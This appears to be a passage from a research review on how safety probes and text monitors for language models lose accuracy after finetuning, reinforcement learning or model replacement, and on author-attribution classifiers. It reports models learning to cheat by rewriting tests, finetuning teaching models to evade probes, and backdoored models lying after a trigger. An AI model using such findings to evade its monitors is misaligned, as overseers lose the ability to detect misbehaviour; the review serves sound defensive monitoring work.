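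Shire and Kim (2026) found that this happens in practice (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*). They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on probes for harmful prompts, then tested the probes after 16 updates between publicly released models. In 10 of 18 tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest rise was from 1.0% to 15.1%, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 probes.

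The fall is more dangerous because an operator might welcome the drop in false alarms without realising that the monitor was also missing more harmful prompts. Between two versions of the instruction-tuned Mistral model, recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973.

Nine of the ten increases came from the ten tests that started with a base model. But most of those tests also used raw text, while the other tests used a chat format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

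To correct this, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set a new threshold from the scores. In the nine tests where they report this fix, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the monitor's real traffic. It also doesn't guarantee the old recall. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, recall was 35% with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

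Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. With one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another, in 13. AUROC had barely fallen in these tests, so realignment had little to restore. A developer who realigns a probe still needs to check its threshold.

Shire and Kim also finetuned the base Mistral model with LoRA on different kinds of data. After 25 training steps on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions. They suggest that safety finetuning moves the activations of harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. The errors were largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400. This pattern may not be general, because there was only one training run for each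 kind of data, but it is a reason not to assume that a brief finetuning is safe to ignore.

At the layers Shire and Kim had selected, AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009 after these LoRA updates, compared with Duan's 0.037. They could not explain the difference. It may be partly because they chose the best layer for each probe and averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan used six fixed layers and a single token.

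### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with many probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained predictors to estimate the change in a probe's AUROC from information available before testing it on the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and properties of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes.

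Duan compared the predictors with lookup tables, which give the average change in similar past cases. To see whether they worked in new situations, Duan tested them on data held out from training. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

| Held out from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
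| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor helped most with an unfamiliar family of updates and least with an unfamiliar model, where it had only one other model to learn from. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, using the predictor to choose them would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods would. Duan recommends using it to decide the order of checks, not to replace them.

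Once the updated model exists, a direct check is better. Shire and Kim estimated each probe's new false-positive rate from the average and spread of its scores on stored harmless prompts. Across many layers, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of those cases. The direct check also correctly left 90% of the other cases unflagged.

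### Reinforcement learning and other heavier training

Duan's finetuning was light, and the two models were small. AI companies train their models much more heavily, usually with supervised finetuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

The developers of the open OLMo models publish a version after each finetuning stage, and the first stage, supervised finetuning, seems to change probes most. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across these versions. The direction barely changed after supervised finetuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 across the later stages, but its similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern in thresholds.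 Supervised finetuning of an OLMo-2 model multiplied the false-positive rate by almost six, though this step also changed the input format. Each of the next two stages changed the rate by less than 10%.

These later stages don't seem to erase the information that probes need. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), newly trained probes for truthfulness made fewer errors on the finetuned versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many labels the researchers used.

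The results for reinforcement learning are mixed. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems, and in some runs the models learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. After training, the directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. The original shortcut direction separated cheating from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, which is encouraging because the cheating emerged during the training.

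Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found much more damage when a model trained on a coding reward. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Retraining the probe raised accuracy to 79.2%, recovering about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's tests. Their probe identified which item the prompt had paired with a given name, so the result may not carry over to monitors for misbehaviour. A blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), *The Probe Went Silent*, describes a worse result from the research organisation FAR.AI, in which the AUROC of deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376 on other kinds of task after ordinary reinforcement learning on code.

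A stable direction does not by itself show that a monitor still works. Shire and Kim compared the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and found that the two models' activations had a similarity of at least 0.99 at every layer they examined, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

Reinforcement learning can also change what the model writes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, responses grew longer during training, and simple probes that averaged over all tokens or read only the last one were very sensitive to the change in length. Switching to an attention probe gave more stable scores. A probe can thus lose accuracy because the text is unfamiliar, even if the model still represents misbehaviour in the same way.

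All these experiments are much smaller than the training runs of leading AI companies. Duan's also involved no deliberate concealment, but Shire and Kim cite other research showing that finetuning can teach a model to evade probes.

### Does finetuning the model hurt text monitors too?

Finetuning a model can't affect a text monitor that reads only users' prompts. Tsatsos trained a simple text classifier on the XSTest prompts, and its AUROC was 0.73 regardless of which model would receive them. The frozen probes still scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on the finetuned models, so a text monitor's stability doesn't necessarily make it the better choice.

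A monitor that reads an agent's actions is more vulnerable to finetuning, because finetuning can change how the agent works and how much it explains. Yan and colleagues found that a prompted monitor's score could fall sharply when the reasoning came from a different model, which suggests that finetuning might have a similar effect. But they compared separate models, not one model before and after finetuning. Duan did not test text monitors, and neither did Shire and Kim.

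To test this directly, researchers could run an agent on the same tasks before and after finetuning, label both sets of transcripts, and run one text monitor on them with a fixed threshold. Comparing AUROC and the false-positive rate between the two sets would show whether the monitor needed only a new threshold or the finetuned agent's misbehaviour had become harder to recognise from its text.

Updating a model can change both the text of its responses and its activations, and both changes could make probes that read responses less accurate. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 after updates for these probes and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Duan's main figures all come from prompts, so they may understate the damage to monitors that watch what an agent does.

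## Can a monitor be moved to a new version or a different model?

Developers can't simply copy a probe to a model that has a different size and layout and shares none of the original model's training, but they can sometimes carry over much of the probe's accuracy. The method with the most detailed evidence describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of texts, and the probe needs no labelled examples from the new model. This method works well on some models and fails on others, and its developers found no reliable way to predict which without labelled tests.

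### Why a copied probe fails

A probe fits the length and layout of one model's activation vectors. Qwen2.5-3B's vectors have 2,048 numbers, for example, and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096.

Two networks of the same size may still represent the same information along different directions, because nothing in training forces the directions to match. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They trained probes to flag unsafe responses by one model and applied them unchanged to the other. The average AUROC was 0.497, no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, probes applied to the other model averaged 0.48, while probes tested on the model they were trained on averaged 0.966.

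Copying did slightly better in a third test, in which each model classified its own response as safe or unsafe. The average was 0.639, but the results varied widely between runs.

### Measuring angles to shared texts

An anchored probe replaces each model's own coordinates with a description that works for any model. The developer chooses k texts, called anchors, and runs them through the model. For each new input, the developer measures the angle between its activation vector and the vector of every anchor:

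s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

The probe reads only the resulting list of angles:

R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Here g(x) is the activation vector for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. The list always has k numbers, however wide or deep the model is.

Suppose a tiny model has vectors of only two numbers, so that each vector is an arrow on a page. There are three anchors: a question about picking locks, which points at 0°, a bread recipe at 90° and an algebra problem at 120°. A request for help stealing a car points at 20°, and a request for a cake recipe points at 80°. Their angles to the anchors are:

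| Input | Lock question | Bread recipe | Algebra problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a car | 20° | 70° | 100° |
| Baking a cake | 80° | 10° | 40° |

A probe trained on these angles might learn to subtract the first from the second. The car request then scores 70 − 20 = 50, and the cake request scores 10 − 80 = −70.

Now suppose a second model arranges the same texts in the same way, but with everything rotated by 150°. The car request points at 170° and the cake request at 230°. The angles to the anchors haven't changed, so the probe gives the same scores as before.

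An ordinary probe that read the first coordinate would fail when moved from the first model to the second. In the first model, that coordinate is cos 20° = 0.94 for the car request and cos 80° = 0.17 for the cake request, so the harmful request scores higher. In the second model, the values are −0.98 and −0.64, so the harmful request scores lower.

Real models don't preserve the angles exactly. If the car request were 35° from the lock question and 60° from the bread recipe in the second model, it would score only 25, which is still well above the cake request's score. The method works as long as both models arrange texts in roughly the same way.

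Bakker and Louizos tested this assumption by hiding which anchors corresponded. They then matched 600 anchors between pairs of models, using only the distances among the anchors within each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Probes moved between models using these imperfect matches had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 using the correct matches. The models therefore share a good deal of structure, though pairs from the same family share more. On one dataset, the method correctly matched 47% of anchors between models of the same family and 5% between models of different families.

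To avoid choosing a layer, Bakker and Louizos join the vectors from all layers before measuring angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produces 131,072 numbers per token, which the method reduces to 600 angles, one for each anchor. To move a probe, the developer runs the same anchors through the new model in the same order and applies the probe's existing weights to the new angles.

### How much accuracy survives the move

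The safety tests used six models and prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled each model's responses, and the probes had to predict those labels from the model's activations. In a separate test with four models, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

Bakker and Louizos treated each model in turn as the new one. The table gives the average AUROC for probes from all the other models, and the AUROC for one selected probe. They selected the probe that did best on the remaining older models, which requires labelled data from several models but none from the new one.

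| Test | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Moved, average | Moved, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Anchoring costs little while the probe stays on its own model, and it improved the mathematics probe. To summarise what survives a move, Bakker and Louizos compare how far each AUROC is above chance:

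share kept = (AUROC on new model − 0.5) / (AUROC on own model − 0.5)

For the selected probe on BeaverTails, this ratio is 0.364 / 0.449, or 81%. It averaged 85% for the two safety datasets, 88% for mathematics and 91% for predicting the correct answers to trivia questions. These figures depend on having several older models to choose from. Without selection, the safety probes kept only about three-quarters.

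The losses were larger when the false-positive rate was fixed at 10%. With the selected probe, recall fell from 82.0% to 63.5% on BeaverTails and from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat. Without selection, it fell to 55.4% and 47.7%, respectively. The losses could be larger still at the lower false-positive rates that rare misbehaviour requires.

These figures also depend on setting the threshold to give exactly 10% false positives on the new model. An operator would need responses from the new model that are known to be good to do this, just as after finetuning.

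Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between Llama models of very different sizes. The probes predicted which of two answers to a question was correct.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model worked much better on the 70-billion-parameter model than on the small one, and almost as well as a probe trained on the large model itself. This is probably because the larger model represents the correct answer more clearly. Developers might be able to save compute by training some probes on a small model. But this test covered only factual knowledge within one model family, and a probe for misbehaviour might not transfer in the same way.

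### Where the move fails

Probes that detect correct answers tend to fail when moved to a model that often answers wrongly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every probe from another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of the six models, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still worked. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the new model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC of the probes moved to it.

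Mathematics probes from other models had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on its own activations reached 0.787. The activations therefore contained information that the transferred probes couldn't use, so a weak model can't explain the failure. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may have contributed, but they couldn't separate it from other differences. Trivia probes transferred to the same model reached 0.944, so successful transfer on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

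Safety probes also did worse on some models outside the original six. The table compares selected probes with anchored probes trained on the new model.

| New model | Toxic-chat, moved | Toxic-chat, trained there | BeaverTails, moved | BeaverTails, trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.726 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.852 |

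The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. These three models gave unsafe responses to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, so a test set of 200 contained about two to ten unsafe responses. Toxic-chat had more, though the Gemma result still varied widely between runs.

How well a probe transfers also depends on which model it comes from. Safety probes from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876 on the other models, while those from Mistral-7B averaged 0.664. Probes transferred only slightly better between models of the same family, and similar size made no difference.

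Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to tell, without labels, when a moved probe would fail. They measured how closely two models agreed on the distances between anchors, but this agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the moved probes' AUROC. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from the new model to check a moved probe. This removes part of the method's advantage, although testing an old probe takes fewer examples than training and testing a new one.

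Anchoring may also restrict the choice of probe. Attention probes did well in several of the studies of ordinary activations, but they did worse than simple averaging when applied to angles. Small neural networks also did badly, with an average AUROC of 0.577 on BeaverTails after being moved to a new model. Rescaling the angles to suit the new model, which requires only the anchors, raised this to 0.765.

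### Anchored probes after finetuning

Anchored probes can also help when developers finetune a model instead of replacing it. In Bakker and Louizos's XSTest experiments, light finetuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B by 0.08 to 0.10, but lowered that of anchored probes by only 0.033 to 0.042. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the drops were 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and 0.001 to 0.012 for anchored ones.

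Combining layers, rather than anchoring, could explain much of the improvement. The successful probes combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over probes that each read one layer. Anchored probes that read only one layer lost between 0.065 and 0.130 on the larger model, which was worse than the ordinary ones. Bakker and Louizos didn't test how much an ordinary probe would lose after finetuning if it read all six layers.

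The anchor vectors from the original model were kept after finetuning. Running the anchors through the updated model gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made the losses larger.

### Learned maps, adapters and reused labels

A developer can instead learn a map that translates one model's activations into another's. The kind of matrix that realigned stale probes can also convert between vectors of different lengths. Bakker and Louizos cite Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who fitted a map for each pair of models. They used the maps to transfer interventions, which are changes to a model's activations that alter its behaviour, but a developer could also use one to convert a new model's activations into inputs for an old probe. Each direction needs its own map, so moving probes between all pairs of ten models would take 90.

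ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only a linear adapter fitted to each model. The adapter converts the model's activations into a form that a shared network can process. The shared network is trained on labelled activations from several models and datasets. ACT-ViT takes more fitting than anchoring does, but an adapter might correct differences that anchors don't, such as those in GPT-OSS-20B. Bakker and Louizos don't compare the accuracy of the three methods.

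Another option is to train a new probe on the same labelled texts, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for each of their nine models.

| Method | What the developer reuses | What each new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored probe | The trained probe | Activations for the anchor texts |
| Learned map | The trained probe | A map from the new model to the old one |
| Shared detector | The main network | A trained adapter |
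| Reused labels | Texts and their labels | Activations for those texts and a new probe |

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a detector loses when its training examples come from a model other than the one it monitors. Their detector assigns each token's activation to one of 800 learned patterns. A small recurrent network then reads the activations and patterns in order and updates a score for how harmful the response is. For each of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B, they trained separate detectors on the model's own responses and on those of each of the other two models.

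They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across all six combinations of models, using another model's responses lowered F1 by at most 0.055. The largest drop was from 0.961 to 0.907, and in one case F1 on completed responses did not fall.

An earlier detector called Kelp was less reliable. Its F1 on completed responses fell from 0.916 to 0.605 when Garg and colleagues trained it for Llama on InternLM's responses. They used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a shift in Kelp's scores could explain part of the drop. A developer who reuses labels should still test the new detector on responses from the new model.

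A developer who still has the labelled data will probably get better results by training a new probe than by moving the old one, because a new probe can fit the new model's activations directly. Moving a probe makes more sense when the labelled data is private or no longer available. Reusing the old data has limits, because its texts contain no examples of the new model's quirks and some of its labels may depend on what the old model believed.

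### Is there a universal signature of deception?

If every model represented deception in the same way, one white-box monitor could check them all. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) argues that models partly share a representation of deception. The main test across models used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, sometimes honestly and sometimes under a role-play instruction to give a false answer. Nyoma described the activations by their similarity to 48 anchors and trained a probe on each model. When tested on the other models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98, averaging 0.933.

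To check that the probes had not just learned to recognise the role-play instruction, Nyoma also told the models to bluff in a game. Probes trained on one kind of lie in one model and tested on the other kind in a different model had an average AUROC of 0.821.

But the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal, probes moved between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90. AUROCs for pairs that included Phi-3 fell sharply, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. Nyoma found that filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly but did not determine why. A probe that reverses its ranking because of filler is responding to something besides deception.

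Even when the lengths match, the contents differ. The prompts for lies ask for a falsehood in both the role-play and the game, so a probe could detect that request instead of the lie. The clearest result, which has a similar weakness, is that a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with equal lengths. That test covered only one model and questions about capital cities.

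Nyoma also proposes a measure of deception that needs no trained probe. It takes the matrix of a text's token activations and calculates how much lies outside the eight strongest directions:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ values are the matrix's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and each gives the strength of one direction. This measure, called residual rank, was more than twice as high in GPT-2 models trained to lie after a trigger as in models trained simply to give the same wrong answers. In three larger models, Nyoma compared honest answers with instructed lies about the same facts. The lie had the higher residual rank in all 92 pairs.

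Text length is a problem here too, because longer texts tend to have a higher residual rank. The trigger made the GPT-2 models' deceptive prompts longer than the comparison prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma matched the lengths with filler, and the lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs. However, the filler was one repeated word, which probably adds fewer new directions than ordinary text would.

The measure also works best when an answer can be compared with an honest answer to the same question, which an operator usually won't have. Without such pairs, the smallest Qwen model's honest mistakes also had a high residual rank.

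The tests across models used only lies that the models were instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues' probes did much worse on models finetuned to hide a behaviour than on instructed lies. A monitor that relies on a signature shared by instructed lies across small models may therefore miss the deception that developers worry about most.

### Detectors that use only a model's outputs

Monitors that use only outputs avoid the problem of incompatible activations, but they can still depend on one model. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes GURI, a hallucination detector that reads the ten most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities. Some commercial services provide this information but hide the model's activations.

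Different models divide text into tokens differently, so GURI splits every candidate token again with one shared tokenizer and gives each piece a fixed random vector. The same string then has the same code whichever model produced it. Like anchoring, this gives the detector a description that doesn't depend on one model's internal layout.

Goldshtein and colleagues moved GURI between three models on three question-answering datasets, which gave 18 tests. In 17 of them, GURI beat a simple score based on the new model's confidence. But it beat LOS-Net, a detector that uses only probabilities, in just five when LOS-Net had been trained on the new model. Training on examples from the new model usually helped more than GURI's richer input did.

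GURI was no better on average than the confidence score when both the model and the dataset changed. The detector finds factual errors whether or not they are deliberate, so these results may not carry over to lies.

A detector that reads only the finished text can also fail on a different model. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained word-frequency classifiers to recognise successful jailbreaks, in which a prompt gets a model to produce content its safety training should prevent. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses had an AUROC of 0.95 on the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 0.52 on Gemma. One trained on Gemma's responses had an AUROC of 0.60 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

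The best classifier for Gemma was trained on distilgpt2, an older, dissimilar model with little safety training, and reached 0.82. Luo and Gowda suggest that weakly aligned models produce more explicit harmful wording, which is easier to recognise in other models' output. The exact figures are uncertain because the models were small, successful jailbreaks were rare in the better-aligned ones, and the labels came from simple rules. Luo and Gowda also found that the classifiers relied partly on words tied to particular topics, which a new model may not use in the same way.

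## What does identifying a text's source model show about model-specific signals?

Attribution means identifying which model or model family wrote a text. It measures how strong a model's stylistic quirks are and how long they last, which matters for any monitor that relies on them, though it doesn't detect misbehaviour itself. A good classifier identifies the right family almost every time on familiar kinds of text, but it makes many more mistakes once newer versions replace the models it learned from.

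### How recognisable is a model's writing?

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the first clear demonstration that modern chat models can be identified from their text. They collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five so that a text's subject would not reveal its source. They then finetuned a text model on 10,000 responses from each to predict the source. The finetuned model correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

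To find out where the signal was, they removed parts of the text and trained a new classifier on what was left.

| What the classifier could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is in word choice. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The differences extended even to very common words, with Claude using "the" and "and" much less often than the other models.

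Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a text 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared Llama models in pairs, and their combined classifier was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also finetuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics with LoRA, then applied the update at strengths from 5% to 100%. The stronger the update, the easier it was to distinguish the model's writing from the original's. But Llama versions at neighbouring strengths were almost impossible to tell apart. A series of small updates could therefore change a model's style a great deal without any one update being noticeable.

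### How ATLAS identifies an author

An ordinary classifier learns whatever differences separate the authors in its training data, and some of those differences may disappear when the subject or the model version changes. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, ATLAS, which learns to imitate each model family's writing and then works out which family most likely produced a given text.

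ATLAS starts with an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and keeps its weights fixed. For each family k, it adds a learned vector before the text and a LoRA update to the weights:

W_k = W + B_k A

W is one of the model's original weight matrices. All the families share A, and each has its own B_k. Everything ATLAS trains amounts to 0.33% of the model's parameters. To train on a text by family k, ATLAS switches on that family's update and adjusts it to make the text's tokens more probable. ATLAS uses the author label only to select which update to train.

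To identify the author of a new text, ATLAS runs the text through each family's version of the model and records the probability that version gives to every token. If ATLAS then chose the family that makes the whole text most probable, a single unusual token could decide the result.

Suppose there are two families, A and B, and a text of five tokens. A's version gives each of the first four tokens a probability of 0.4, and B's gives each 0.2. For the last token, A's version gives 0.001 and B's gives 0.1. A's version gives four of the five tokens a higher probability, but the whole text is about six times as probable under B's, because the ratio of A's probability to B's is 2⁴ × 0.01 = 0.16.

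ATLAS limits this effect by clipping. The score for family k on token t is

r_k,t = Πⱼ min(p_k,t / p_j,t, 1)^(1/T)

where p_k,t is the probability that family k's version gives the token, and the product covers all the other families j. The formula caps each ratio at 1, so a family gets no extra credit for winning a token by a wide margin. It can lose at most one point on any token. With T = 1, A scores 1 on each of the first four tokens and 0.01 on the last, an average of 0.80. B scores 0.5 on each of the first four and 1 on the last, an average of 0.60, so A wins.

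A larger T softens the penalties. ATLAS averages the scores over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, which gives 0.85 for A and 0.79 for B, and picks the family with the highest average. In a smaller training run, clipping raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

### New subjects and new versions

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on texts of about 90 to 220 words from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained it on news, encyclopaedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews written by one version from each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new versions were three later releases from each family, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and the new subjects were patents and forum questions, written under a different system prompt.

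The table also shows results for Sun and colleagues' method, and for ATLAS on the more general task of telling machine text from human text.

| Test | Author, ATLAS | Author, Sun and colleagues' method | Machine or human, ATLAS (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1.0000 |
| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.0% | 0.9996 |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% | 1.0000 |
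| New subjects and versions | 74.3% | 65.3% | 0.9975 |

The two methods are almost equally accurate on familiar text, so that test alone would not show which one stays accurate for longer. New model versions reduced accuracy far more than new subjects did, and accuracy fell further with each later release. The errors also varied between model families. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of texts by newer Gemini models and 13.7% of those by newer GPT models to Claude, but still recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts. An operator who relied on average accuracy would not know that one family had become much harder to recognise.

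Increasing the training set from 1,000 to about 30,000 texts per family from the old versions raised accuracy on new versions only slightly, from 80.1% to 84.4%. Adding a few examples from the new version will probably help a monitor that relies on writing style more than adding many from the old one.

Changing a model's size seems to affect accuracy less than replacing it with a new generation. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) introduced a collection of news articles by seven open models. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on this collection. When they then replaced the small Llama and Qwen models with versions of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%.

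Telling machine text from human text was much more stable. Even with new subjects and new versions, ATLAS caught 97% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. This gives some support to general monitors, because it shows that a broad category can remain recognisable when the differences within it become harder to detect. The support is limited because choosing between two classes is easier than choosing between five families, and AUROC and accuracy are different measures. Familiar training data also mattered. Four detectors that had not trained on this benchmark had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.82, so a detector built for a general task may still perform poorly on unfamiliar data.

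Language also limits attribution. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) tested attribution in 18 languages and found that classifiers carried over poorly between dissimilar languages and scripts.

### When another model rewrites the text

A style signal can also disappear while the author stays the same. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained classifiers to recognise seven models from their writing about financial risk. Other models then rewrote the texts, with the style rewrite imitating the risk sections of company filings.

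| Text | Word-frequency classifier | Transformer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten in another style | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the transformer did worse than chance after the style rewrite. A classifier that could abstain still named a single wrong author for 41% of the rewritten texts.

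Sun and colleagues' accuracy was still 91.4% after paraphrasing, which seems to contradict these results. But they trained new classifiers on the paraphrased text, while Armstrong's main results come from classifiers trained only on originals. Armstrong also tested a classifier based on short strings of characters, which identified 49% of authors after the style rewrite when trained only on originals and 99.3% when its training included that kind of rewrite. The rewritten text still contained much of the information, but in a form the old classifier couldn't use. Duan found the same pattern in probes after finetuning, where retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy.

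The classifier could still distinguish machine text from Armstrong's human sample after every kind of rewriting, with an AUROC above 0.9999. However, the human texts were paragraphs from company filings, while the machine texts were summaries. The classifier may have used differences in document type as well as authorship, so the result may not hold for other human writing.

### Do an agent's actions reveal the model?

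A model's style is less visible when the task dictates most of the answer. In a test with eight model families, Modarres and colleagues identified the source of arguments and advice 95% of the time, but only 36% when the models had to rewrite a given text. An agent's individual commands are often just as constrained, but it has more freedom in choosing which commands to run.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified 24 models from how each model carried out coding tasks. The tasks tested whether an agent checked its edits, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when a test contradicted the specification. Accuracy ranged from 91.4% to 98.9%, depending on the harness (the software that runs the agent and gives it tools). The best of three methods based on the models' responses was 67% to 81% accurate.

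These habits depend on the harness as well as the model. Wang and colleagues collected separate reference data for each harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models from the actions and timing of web-browsing agents, but their classifiers performed almost at chance when the harness changed. Training on two harnesses together raised the average F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. A monitor that has learned an agent's habits could therefore become unreliable after a harness update, even if the model stays the same.

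Attribution could help an operator notice when a monitor needs checking. If a company uses a model through an outside provider, the provider might replace it without notice, and a classifier could detect that the agent's behaviour no longer matches the original model's. But the classifier also has to handle models that weren't in its training data. When Wang and colleagues included such models, their method recognised 71% to 76% of samples from known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models as coming from known ones. With these error rates, a mismatch is enough reason to check the monitor, but it doesn't prove that the model has changed.

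### How an author classifier can pass for a monitor

Knowing which model wrote a text or took an action doesn't show that either was misbehaviour. But if the source model correlates with the misbehaviour label in the training data, a classifier that only identifies the model can look like an excellent misbehaviour monitor.

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on 1,000 bad actions, all by model A, and 1,000 good ones, all by model B. The monitor learns only to tell which model produced an action, with 98% accuracy. On test data collected in the same way, it flags 980 of the 1,000 bad actions and 20 of the 1,000 good ones, so it appears to have 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

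The developer then uses it to monitor model A, which takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them bad. The monitor flags 98 of the bad actions, as the test predicted, but also 979,902 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 0.01% of the actions it flags are bad, the same share the developer would expect from picking actions at random. On model B, the monitor would raise few false alarms but would catch only about 2% of bad actions.

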